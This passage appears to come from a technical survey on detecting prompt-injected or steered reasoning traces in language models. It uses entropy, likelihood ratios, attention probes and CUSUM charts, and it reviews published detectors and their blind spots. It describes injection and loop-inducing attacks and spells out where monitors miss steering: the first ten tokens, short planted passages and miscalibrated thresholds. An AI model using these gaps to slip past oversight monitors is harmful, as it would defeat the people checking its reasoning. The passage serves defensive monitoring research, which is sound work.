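| Reference | Main assumption | Harmless changes that can look like an attack |
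|---|---|---|
| Fixed system prompt | Normal traces are about as predictable as the system prompt | A new language, a technical topic, a harder question |
| The same trace scored without the prompt | A normal trace depends little on the details of the prompt | Unusual names or data, a long question, a house style |
| Past traces on similar questions | The new question resembles the old ones | Any topic, language or difficulty missing from the sample; a model update |
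| Earlier turns of the same conversation | The early turns were clean and the conversation stays much the same | A change of subject or language, a harder follow-up question |

Operators usually keep the system prompt fixed, so its tokens provide a ready-made sample. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compute the model's uncertainty, or entropy, at each of these tokens. They take the median of the values, $\hat\mu_0$, as the centre and estimate the spread as

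$$\hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|H_i - \hat\mu_0|,$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy at token $i$. The factor 1.4826 makes the estimate match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A later token with entropy $H_t$ gets the score $(H_t - \hat\mu_0)/\hat\sigma_0$.

Medians keep a few odd tokens from distorting the reference. Suppose five tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0. The median is 0.5 and the estimated spread is 0.59, so a later token with an entropy of 1.7 scores 2.0. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the value of 3.0 raises the centre to 0.98 and the spread to 1.16, so the same token scores only 0.6.

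Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that user requests, including malicious ones, had entropies similar to those of the system prompt. They did not check whether the same holds for reasoning traces, and it may not, because a person wrote the system prompt, whereas the model draws the trace from its own predictions. The system prompt also fails as a reference if the attacker has altered it, as in one of the attacks that Park and colleagues tested.

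Park and colleagues instead score the finished trace a second time with the whole input removed. This handles changes of topic and language better, because both scores cover the same words. But it also removes the user's question. A normal trace about the library becomes less likely when the 6 shelves, 14 books and 19 loans are missing from the model's input. A trace that answers a question full of invented names and figures will therefore look more suspicious than one that answers a generic question.

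A builder could delete only the text that an attacker might have written, such as a retrieved web page or the worked examples, and keep the user's question in both versions. This requires a clear boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and a legitimate page with new facts would still make the trace more likely than it would be without the page.

Past traces can match the new one in language and difficulty if someone has collected enough of each kind. Standard guarantees for this comparison require exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Xie argues that this assumption is hard to justify for a deployed model because users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change and developers update the model.

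In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored AI-drafted clinical notes at a hospital, together with the clinicians' edits, over the 60 days before and after a known model update. Their monitors detected the change, but many of the rheumatologists who used the tool said that the update had improved the structure of the notes and removed unnecessary information. An operator looking for attacks would have had to treat the alarm as false, even though the change was real.

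Zhou and colleagues needed only 30 past texts to control the average run length, but that figure doesn't apply to a detector that judges each trace separately. Their method compares new texts with an average over the old ones, and an average can be estimated reasonably well from a small sample. A limit that only one normal trace in 100 should cross depends on rare extreme values, and 30 traces contain almost no information about those.

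Earlier turns of the conversation can serve as a reference because they have the same user and system prompt as the current turn, and often the same topic. But if the hostile text arrived with the first message, it may have steered every turn, so the reference could already be manipulated, as the opening tokens of a trace could be.

When a model uses tools, its expected actions can serve as another reference. Just before each tool call runs, *ActGuard* (2026) compares it with a short forecast of the calls the task should need next. An agent may have good reasons to change its plan, so a mismatch alone does not block the call. The system looks for text in earlier tool outputs that is connected to the call, and a second model classifies that text as malicious or not.

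### What a detector can measure

| Measurement | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none |
| Entropy | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | A sum over the vocabulary at each token |
| Likelihood ratio | Probabilities for a given text, with and without the prompt | One forward pass per trace |
| Trace length | A token count | None |
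| Distance between embeddings | The text | One run of an embedding model |
| Verifier's score | The text | One or more calls to a language model |
| Entropy in intermediate layers | Hidden states | One projection onto the vocabulary per layer and token |
| Attention shares | Attention weights | Storing and summing the weights |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | One weighted sum |

The log-probability of a token is $\log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, and its negative, the surprisal, is high when the token is unexpected. Surprisal works reasonably well on text that somebody else wrote, such as a prompt. It is weak on a trace because the model drew each token from the same distribution that supplies the probability, and that distribution is conditioned on the attacker's prompt. In the library example, the steered model gives "One" a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.11. The normal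 continuation, "The", has a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.22, so the planted sentence starts with the less surprising token.

Entropy is the surprisal averaged over all the tokens that the model might have drawn:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, r_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, r_{<t}).$$

Entropy and average surprisal measure how certain the model was about its next token, but not whether that certainty came from the question or from an attacker. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.56 nats. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 1.39 nats. When software draws tokens directly from these probabilities, the average surprisal over a long trace is close to the average entropy, whether or not anyone has steered the model.

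It is also unclear whether manipulation raises or lowers entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues add up only increases, which suits the strings they studied, but a prompt that dictates the reasoning might make the model more certain and so lower the entropy of the trace. The two researchers chose entropy because the system prompt provides a reference for it, although a CUSUM on log-probabilities worked better on the one model where they compared both measures. Computing entropy from a service that returns only text would require repeated sampling, which they leave as an open problem.

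A likelihood ratio avoids the main weakness of both measures by changing the context. For each token, Park and colleagues compute

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t}).$$

Only the first term includes the input $x$. A tiny constant added to the second probability prevents division by zero. The table uses invented probabilities for the library example.

| Token | With the input | Without it | $s_t$ |
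|---|---|---|---|
| "14", copied from the question in step 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| "84", after "6 × 14 =" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| "One", at the start of the planted sentence | 0.9 | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| "catalogue", later in that sentence | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |

The arithmetic contributes almost nothing, because 6 × 14 is 84 with or without the question. The planted words and the harmless "14" both contribute a lot. The average of $s_t$ over the tokens the model might draw is a KL divergence, so it can never be negative. Normal traces therefore push the total upwards too, and a chart has to subtract an allowance for this. Park and colleagues also skip the first ten tokens, where the model has little text to go on without the input and its predictions vary widely. Any steering in those ten tokens is therefore not counted.

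The second score takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the whole trace at once. On school arithmetic problems with Llama 3 8B, the pass took 0.21 seconds and about 3 trillion arithmetic operations. Chain-of-Scrutiny, in which the model writes out a check of its reasoning, took 1.15 seconds and about 6 trillion. Onion, an older method that removes tokens one at a time and rescores the text each time, took 8.95 seconds and nearly 1,200 trillion.

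Some commercial services report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Park and colleagues think these would be enough for outside users, provided the service can score text they supply. But a planted token will often be missing from the list when the input is absent. The smallest listed probability is then an upper limit for the missing one, which gives the builder a lower limit for $s_t$.

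### Measuring the text alone

Trace length is easy to measure, but misleading cues can make a trace longer or shorter, and a difficult question can produce a long trace without any attack. Length is more useful for matching a trace to past traces of similar length than as an alarm.

An embedding model turns a text into a vector $\phi(r)$, so that texts with similar content lie close together. One simple measurement is the distance from the centre of $m$ past traces $z_1, \dots, z_m$:

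$$d(r) = \Big\lVert \phi(r) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(z_i) \Big\rVert.$$

Zhou and colleagues tested a monitor based on this distance on a stream of restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The monitor responds to many kinds of change but is not especially sensitive to any of them, and it was slow to detect this one. A monitor that measured change only in a direction defined by sample texts about ambience was also slow, even though ambience was the right topic. Monitors that kept relearning what had changed were faster, and the fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews.

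Neither approach is well suited to detecting a steered trace. The text is still a library problem with the sentence about catalogues in it, so its distance from other library problems may hardly change, while an unmanipulated question about chemistry would be much further from them. The adaptive monitors have to learn from a series of changed texts, and an attack on one conversation may produce only one.

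A verifier is a language model that reads the question and the trace and scores whether the reasoning is sound. Chain-of-Scrutiny normally gives only a yes or a no, so Park and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a number. A verifier can catch the catalogues by checking the trace against the question, but it can also give a low score to a correct argument that it cannot follow, so hard questions may raise its false alarms. With Qwen3 32B, Chain-of-Scrutiny took between 15 and 43 seconds per case, depending on the dataset, while the likelihood ratio took at most 0.25 seconds.

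### Entropy inside the model

The entropies above come from the model's last layer. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also computed them at earlier layers, using a method called the logit lens. It treats the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

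Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a raw score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The entropy of $p_t^{(\ell)}$ measures uncertainty partway through the computation. Eight layers per model were enough, and a single forward pass produced all the values.

One study compared harmful and harmless prompts on three models and looked for a trend in entropy across each prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier to the later, minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. A simpler score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. The table gives AUROCs at a layer about 69 per cent of the way through each model.

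| Model | Trend in harmful prompts | Kendall's $\tau$ | Monotonicity | Monotonicity against look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falling | 0.798 | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | Falling | 0.752 | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | Rising | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The last column uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests in style. An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmless prompt usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful one. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal follows a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness, and can be interpreted only relative to the chosen set of harmless prompts. They have not yet compared it with simple baselines such as prompt length, so length may explain part of the high figures.

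The gain from intermediate layers also depends on the model. At the last layer, the AUROC for Kendall's $\tau$ dropped to 0.458 on Gemma but only to 0.743 on Qwen3. The trend runs the opposite way on Gemma, so a builder has to establish its direction for each model. All of these results concern prompts, and nobody has shown that the same trends appear while a model writes a steered trace.

### Attention and hidden states

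When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, used these weights to follow reasoning as it happens. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the share of attention that goes to the prompt at position $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{p} A^{(l)}_{s,j},$$

where $A^{(l)}_{s,j}$ is the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$. (The formula printed in the paper sums over the generated text instead, which gives essentially one minus this share.) Their other measurement concerns words that occur in both the prompt and the generated text. If $q_P(v)$ is word $v$'s share of the attention within the prompt and $q_G(v)$ its share within the generated text, the similarity at one layer is

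$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\lvert q_P(v) - q_G(v)\rvert,$$

which they average over the layers.

A small classifier uses the trend in the first measurement, the level of the second and the number of tokens so far to assign the trace to one of four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or endless looping. Its accuracy averaged 89.8 per cent across five models. On one of the models, the similarity averaged 0.81 and 0.71 in the two normal states, 0.12 in excessive reflection and 0.39 in looping.

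For three kinds of attack, the combined probability of the two abnormal states reached 50 per cent at tokens 75, 997 and 450 on average, before repetition began at tokens 994, 2,141 and 4,447 respectively. A fixed length limit would have been a worse guide, because useful reflection can also run long.

However, these attacks waste the model's computing time rather than steer it toward a chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues label a trace as direct answering whether or not the answer is correct, so the steered library trace, which goes straight to 59, would count as normal.

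*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides better evidence that attention reflects steering. For each of two models, it compares five methods on 2,000 prompts with injected instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. It then separates the injections that the model followed from those it did not. The table shows the AUROC for three of the methods.

| Method | Qwen3.6, followed | Qwen3.6, not followed | Gemma 4, followed | Gemma 4, not followed |
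|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction. PIShield is a linear probe trained to detect injections. It did best on the attacks that failed, which matter least to someone looking for steered traces. A model that follows an injected instruction has to draw on it while forming the response, and measuring attention gets closer to that process than probing for suspicious text.

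The exposure probe from Dong and colleagues had AUROCs above 0.93 in their own tests, but in this comparison it reached 0.836 on Qwen3.6 and 0.683 on Gemma 4 across all attacks. The drop shows how much such probes depend on the layout of the prompt, but it is not a fair measure of the original probe, because Gupta and Tembey adapted each method to their own prompts. They also cite work in which probes had learned to detect the length of a text or the dataset it came from.

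In one reported set of 626 attempts to pass off injected text as a model's own chain of thought, a probe estimated how closely the model's internal representation of the text resembled that of real reasoning. The attempts succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest resemblance scores and 90 per cent in the group with the highest.

Most of these methods give a single reading before the trace begins, but a CUSUM needs a series of readings, so the builder would have to repeat the measurement as the model writes. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which usually means an open-weight model or the developer's own servers. Because internal states differ from model to model, Xie recommends designing a monitor around the observable record first and treating internal states as an optional refinement.

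### Failure over a hundred turns

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested several of these choices together on long conversations in which no one attacked the models. The aim was to see whether a monitor without access to the correct answers could detect that the models' answers were getting worse.

A preliminary experiment used 48 arithmetic problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. Keeping the model's own earlier replies in the conversation lowered the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 90 to 69 per cent and that of Mistral-7B from 35 to 6 per cent. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96 to 85 per cent, which could be due to chance. Measures of reasoning quality before the last turn did not predict which problems the models would get wrong.

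The main experiment used dialogues of 100 turns. At each turn the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or a payment from a budget, and asked a question with an exact answer. Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each model and ran 30 dialogues per model in two versions. In one version the model received the full conversation, and in the other it received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state, which a separate program computed.

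| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | With the summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within roughly twenty turns, even in dialogues whose questions stayed easy. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no period of normal accuracy to use as a reference. A conversation with hostile text in its first message would have the same problem.

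The quality measures showed little of the collapse in accuracy. Coherence was one minus the average probability, as estimated by a small language model, that a step contradicted the next. Stability was the similarity of three reasoning texts sampled from the same context, and consistency was how often their answers agreed. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three measures, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Over the same period, coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.79 to 0.64, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

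Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong total can reason from it coherently and in much the same way each time. A consistency check could miss the catalogues for the same reason.

Some of the dialogues also contained scheduled changes in difficulty, so the detectors had known changes to find. Şenol tried CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA and two methods from machine learning, DDM and ADWIN, mostly on averages over the last 20 turns. An alarm counted if it came within 33 turns of the change, and the target was false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of the unchanged dialogues. With the full history, the unchanged dialogues were collapsing as well. When the detectors tracked accuracy, most set-ups had no threshold that met the 5 per cent target. On the other measures, they caught at most 11 per cent of the changes.

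The summaries removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changed dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged dialogues, respectively. Anyone who tunes a trace detector on one model should expect to recalibrate it for another.

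The design caused part of the failure. The averaging prevented any alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34, and a programming error had disabled ADWIN. Fixing this error did not change any of the conclusions. A later CUSUM without the averaging, using turns 1 to 30 as its reference, caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in accuracy, but its thresholds still did not transfer between models. It caught only 5 to 8 on coherence, which a monitor can compute without the correct answers.

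The other part was a shortage of data. If accuracy is $p_0$ before a change and $p_1$ after it, and a monitor averages $n$ independent answers, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the chance of detection and $z$ is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. The smallest detectable drop is 0.24 when initial accuracy is 0.8, there are 20 answers, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Allowing for repeated checks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises it to 0.38. In simulations of the actual detectors, the smallest drop detectable from a single dialogue was about 0.5, whereas the scheduled changes were between 0.1 and 0.3. Pooling six dialogues reduced the smallest detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1.

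The detection rates from these dialogues are weak evidence of recall on steered traces. Şenol did not collect token probabilities, and lists entropy and comparisons with a fresh context as signals still to be tested. The same formula applies to traces, which supply a measurement at every token and so can hold far more data than 100 turns. For a standardised token measurement, it gives a detectable shift of 0.39 standard deviations over a steered passage of 40 tokens and 0.79 over a passage of ten, if the tokens are independent and the monitor tests exactly that passage. Neither condition holds for real traces, so the shift has to be larger. Pooling could help against an attack that recurs, such as a relay service that adds the same corrupted examples to every request, but not when a user's model has just read one planted web page.

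## Building a CUSUM for a reasoning trace

We rarely know where a steered passage begins, so we can't test exactly those 40 or ten tokens. A CUSUM checks every possible starting point at once, with a little arithmetic per token.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running total

Suppose each token gives a measurement $X_t$, which has density $f_0$ in normal text and $f_1$ in steered text. The log-likelihood ratio

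$$\ell_t = \log \frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}$$

is positive when the measurement is more typical of steered text and negative when it is more typical of normal text. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, its average is $-D(f_0\|f_1)$ before the change and $+D(f_1\|f_0)$ after it, where $D$ is the KL divergence. The total $S_t = \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t$ therefore tends to fall while the text is normal and to rise once steering begins. Its lowest point so far is a good guess at where the change happened, and the CUSUM is the height of the total above that point:

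$$W_t = S_t - \min_{0 \le j \le t} S_j = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The two forms agree because the difference is zero whenever the total reaches a new low and otherwise changes by $\ell_t$. Subtracting the lowest total also selects the starting point that gives the strongest evidence for steering.

Now let $Z_t$ be a standardised score that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 in normal text and $\delta$ in steered text. The ratio becomes

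$$\ell_t = \tfrac12 Z_t^2 - \tfrac12 (Z_t - \delta)^2 = \delta\left(Z_t - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

Dividing by $\delta$ gives the usual form of the chart:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad k = \tfrac{\delta}{2}.$$

The alarm comes at the first token $\tau$ where $W_\tau \ge h$. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* takes the step after the last zero as the estimate of the change point:

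$$\hat\nu = 1 + \max\{t < \tau : W_t = 0\}.$$

In Lucas and Saccucci's simulated series, the alarm came at observation 16 and the last zero was at observation 10, so the estimated start of the change is observation 11, which is correct. The estimate is often less exact. A few high scores just before the change can make it too early, and a reset just after can make it too late.

The chart works only if the average score is below $k$ in normal text and above $k$ in steered text. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* that adding the entropy to the log-probability of each chosen token does not meet this condition, because the sum averages zero at every token whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues' likelihood ratio averages above zero even on normal traces, so its $k$ has to be larger than that average.

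### Choosing k and h

The allowance $k$ determines how large a shift must be before the total climbs, and the threshold $h$ determines how much evidence the chart needs to signal a change. According to Franck and colleagues, the usual practice is to set $k$ to half the smallest shift the user wants to detect quickly, then choose $h$ to give an acceptable average run length on normal data. *Change Detection Algorithms* also suggests designing for the most likely shift, or for the one that would do the most harm if missed.

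A simulated series in Xie and colleagues' survey shows how the choice of threshold $h$ trades detection delay against false alarms. The mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at observation 112.

David Siegmund's 1985 approximation gives the average run length without simulation. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it for its simplicity. For independent, normally distributed scores,

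$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

Here $\delta$ is the actual shift, which is 0 on normal data. The total moves in jumps, so it usually overshoots the threshold, and the 1.166 corrects for this.

With $k = 0.5$, normal data have $\Delta = -0.5$, and the formula reduces to $2(e^b - b - 1)$. For $h = 5$:

$$b = 6.166, \qquad e^b = 476.3, \qquad \text{ARL} = 2(476.3 - 6.166 - 1) \approx 938.$$

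The textbook figure of 465 for a common CUSUM setting applies to two charts used together, one for increases and one for decreases. The pair raises false alarms twice as often as a single chart. A builder who doesn't know whether steering raises or lowers entropy would need both.

Run lengths on normal data are roughly exponential, so the chart would flag about $1 - e^{-5000/938}$, or 99.5 per cent, of normal 5,000-token traces.

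To flag only one normal trace in 100, the average run length $A$ has to satisfy $e^{-5000/A} = 0.99$, which gives $A = 5000/0.01005 \approx 497{,}500$, or roughly 500,000 tokens. The threshold follows from

$$2(e^b - b - 1) = 500{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; e^b \approx 250{,}013 \;\Rightarrow\; b = 12.43 \;\Rightarrow\; h \approx 11.3.$$

After a shift of one standard deviation, $\Delta = 0.5$ and the average delay is $2(e^{-b} + b - 1) \approx 22.9$ tokens, compared with 10.3 at $h = 5$. The higher threshold makes the run length on normal data more than 500 times longer but adds only about 13 tokens to the delay, because the run length grows exponentially with $h$ and the delay grows linearly.

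The choice of $k$ matters more when the shift is small. Both charts below have a run length of 500,000 on normal data.

| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Delay with k = 0.5, h = 11.3 | Delay with k = 0.25, h = 20.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,940 tokens | 488 tokens |
| 0.5 | 154 | 80 |
| 1 | 23 | 29 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |

Either chart would usually detect a shift of one standard deviation within a steered passage of 40 tokens, but neither would usually detect a shift half that size.

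Alshaalan and Rodrigues set $k = 0$ in their main experiments. At $\Delta = 0$, the run length in Siegmund's approximation is $b^2$, which is only 38 tokens at $h = 5$. A run length of 500,000 tokens would need a threshold of about 706. They chose $h$ using labelled prompts rather than this formula, so their result can't be extended to a 5,000-token trace by keeping the same threshold.

### What the optimality results assume

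Statisticians favour the CUSUM because of two results. Both concern which rule has the shortest worst-case average delay, among all rules whose average run length on normal data is at least $\gamma$. The worst case is the combination of change time and earlier measurements that makes the average delay longest.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very large $\gamma$. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, give the result as

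$$\text{worst-case delay} \sim \frac{\log \gamma}{I}, \qquad I = D(f_1\|f_0).$$

A shift of one standard deviation gives $I = 0.5$ nats per token. With $\gamma = 500{,}000$, the formula gives a delay of 13.1/0.5, or about 26 tokens, close to the 23 from Siegmund's approximation. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved without taking a limit that, for every $\gamma$, a CUSUM whose run length is exactly $\gamma$ has the shortest worst-case delay.

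Both results assume that the measurements are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change lasts. A reasoning trace breaks all of these assumptions. The first word of a planted sentence is often much less expected than the rest, so its tokens don't share one distribution. Different attacks produce different distributions, and the planted passage may end after a sentence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say that their detector does not inherit the optimality guarantees because successive tokens depend on one another and entropy is not a likelihood ratio.

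Dependence between observations would not by itself rule out an optimality guarantee. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1998 extension by Tze Leung Lai that replaces each density with a conditional density given all earlier observations. The resulting CUSUM is still optimal in Lorden's limiting sense if the average log-likelihood ratio after the change settles at a positive value and some further conditions hold.

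A language model already computes conditional probabilities, so this version looks well suited to reasoning traces. The ratio it requires is

$$\log P(r_t \mid \text{steering prompt}, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid \text{clean prompt}, r_{<t}).$$

But the monitor has only the prompt the model received, not a clean version of it. The score that Park and colleagues compute without any prompt is only a substitute for the second term, because normal traces do not come from the no-prompt distribution. Deleting only the untrusted text gives a closer substitute, but then a harmless page can also raise the ratio.

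### When neighbouring tokens are correlated

Suppose that each score keeps half of the previous one:

$$Z_t = 0.5\,Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

This is a first-order autoregression. If the random terms $\varepsilon_t$ have variance 0.75, each score still has variance 1, and a histogram of scores looks the same as before. Their sum varies more, however, because high scores now come in runs. The long-run variance per token is

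$$1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 3.$$

The simplest adjustment puts this variance into Siegmund's formula. With $k = 0.5$ and normal data,

$$\text{ARL} \approx 6\left(e^{b/3} - \tfrac{b}{3} - 1\right).$$

At the threshold of 11.3, $b/3 = 4.143$ and $e^{b/3} = 63.0$, so the run length is $6(63.0 - 5.143) \approx 347$. The chart now averages about 350 tokens between false alarms instead of the intended 500,000.

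That figure is too low because the correction of 1.166 is for independent scores. With a correlation of 0.5, a score of $x$ adds an expected $x/2 + x/4 + \dots = x$ over the following tokens, so the current score must be added to $W_t$. When the chart crosses the threshold, $W_t$ overshoots by about 0.67 and the current score averages about 1.42. Their sum is 2.1, compared with 0.58 for independent scores. The correction applies once at the threshold and once at zero, so 1.166 becomes about 4.2 and the run length rises to about 1,000. For a pair of charts with $k = 0.5$ and an intended run length of 200, the same calculation gives a run length of 37, compared with Bourazas's figure of 38 for a chart with the same intended run length and correlation.

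Even with a run length of 1,000 tokens, the chart would flag more than 99 per cent of normal 5,000-token traces. Restoring the run length to 500,000 tokens requires $b = 34.0$, which means a threshold of about 30. The chart would then detect a shift of one standard deviation after about 62 tokens instead of 23.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many earlier studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on autoregressive data. The value of 0.5 here is only an example, and a builder should estimate the correlation from normal traces at many distances between tokens. Small correlations that persist over a long paragraph can have a larger total than a single large correlation between neighbouring tokens.

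### Four remedies and their costs

Scoring whole steps instead of tokens removes most of the correlation. In the same autoregression, the mean of 20 tokens has a variance of 0.14 (independent tokens would give 0.05), and neighbouring means have a correlation of 0.04. A shift of one standard deviation per token becomes 2.7 standard deviations per step. A 5,000-token trace then has 250 steps, and one false alarm per 100 traces needs a run length of about 24,900 steps. With $k = 1.34$, Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of 3.1 and a delay of about three steps, or 60 tokens. However, a short planted passage gets averaged with the normal text around it. The steered library trace has only two steps after the change, so a shift of this size would usually go undetected.

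A builder who models the correlation can keep a score for every token. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that if only the mean changes, a CUSUM on the residuals $Z_t - 0.5Z_{t-1}$ is equivalent to one on independent data. But a lasting shift of 1 in the scores becomes a shift of only 0.5 in the residuals, or 0.58 of their standard deviation. With the best $k$ for that shift and a run length of 500,000, the delay is again about 62 tokens. Using residuals makes the false-alarm calculation valid, but correlated tokens still carry less information about the shift than independent ones would.

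This method also depends on having the right model, and the equivalence fails if steering changes the correlation as well as the mean. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) adds random error to an autoregressive process, which may be closer to a trace where uncertainty changes gradually but individual tokens vary a lot. Simple residuals from that process are still correlated.

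A model may be more uncertain while setting up a problem than while stating its answer, and a chart with a fixed centre line could treat that ordinary pattern as a change. Calibrating by position addresses this by comparing each score only with scores from the same part of normal traces. This divides the reference sample into smaller groups, and the later groups may be very small because few traces are that long. Calibrating by position also doesn't remove the correlation.

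The most direct remedy is to set $h$ from whole normal traces. The builder runs the finished chart on each trace, records the highest value of $W_t$, and sets $h$ so that only an acceptable share of these maxima exceed it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the same maximum as their score for a whole prompt. This method doesn't assume independent tokens, a normal distribution or a constant mean, because the recorded maxima already reflect any departure from these conditions. It requires normal traces that resemble future ones, and each trace provides only one maximum, however long it is.

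A longer trace also has more chances to cross the threshold, so in the independent example, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal traces at 5,000 tokens would flag about 4 per cent at 20,000. The number of traces a builder needs to set a reliable threshold depends on how rare attacks are.

### A test on a small reasoning model

Ettifouri and colleagues combined windows of tokens, calibration by position and a threshold set from whole traces. Their monitor is designed to detect loops and other unproductive stretches of reasoning, and they did not test it on a model under attack. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compressed to four bits per parameter.

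Every 32 tokens, the monitor scores the latest 64. The score combines entropy, surprisal, repeated phrases, rising confidence on those phrases, and sudden changes in entropy in either direction. The monitor then compares the score with $n$ reference scores from the same part of other traces:

$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

A small $q$ means an unusual window, although with 99 reference scores $q$ can't go below 0.01. The monitor turns $q$ into a factor

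$$e = \tfrac14 \sum_{\gamma} \gamma\, q^{\gamma - 1}, \qquad \gamma \in \{0.1,\, 0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.7\},$$

and adds $\log e$ to a total that resets at zero. A typical window with $q = 0.5$ lowers the total by 0.58, and one with $q = 0.01$ raises it by 1.69. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the threshold was 11.43. Starting from zero, the monitor would need seven windows in a row at $q = 0.01$ to raise an alarm, and these span 256 tokens.

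If each factor averaged no more than 1 given everything before it, the average run length on normal traces would be at least $e^h$ windows, or about 92,000 at this threshold. Ettifouri and colleagues do not prove this condition, because the windows overlap and depend on one another. They therefore call the method "CUSUM-shaped" and describe the threshold as an empirical operating point with no theoretical false-alarm guarantee.

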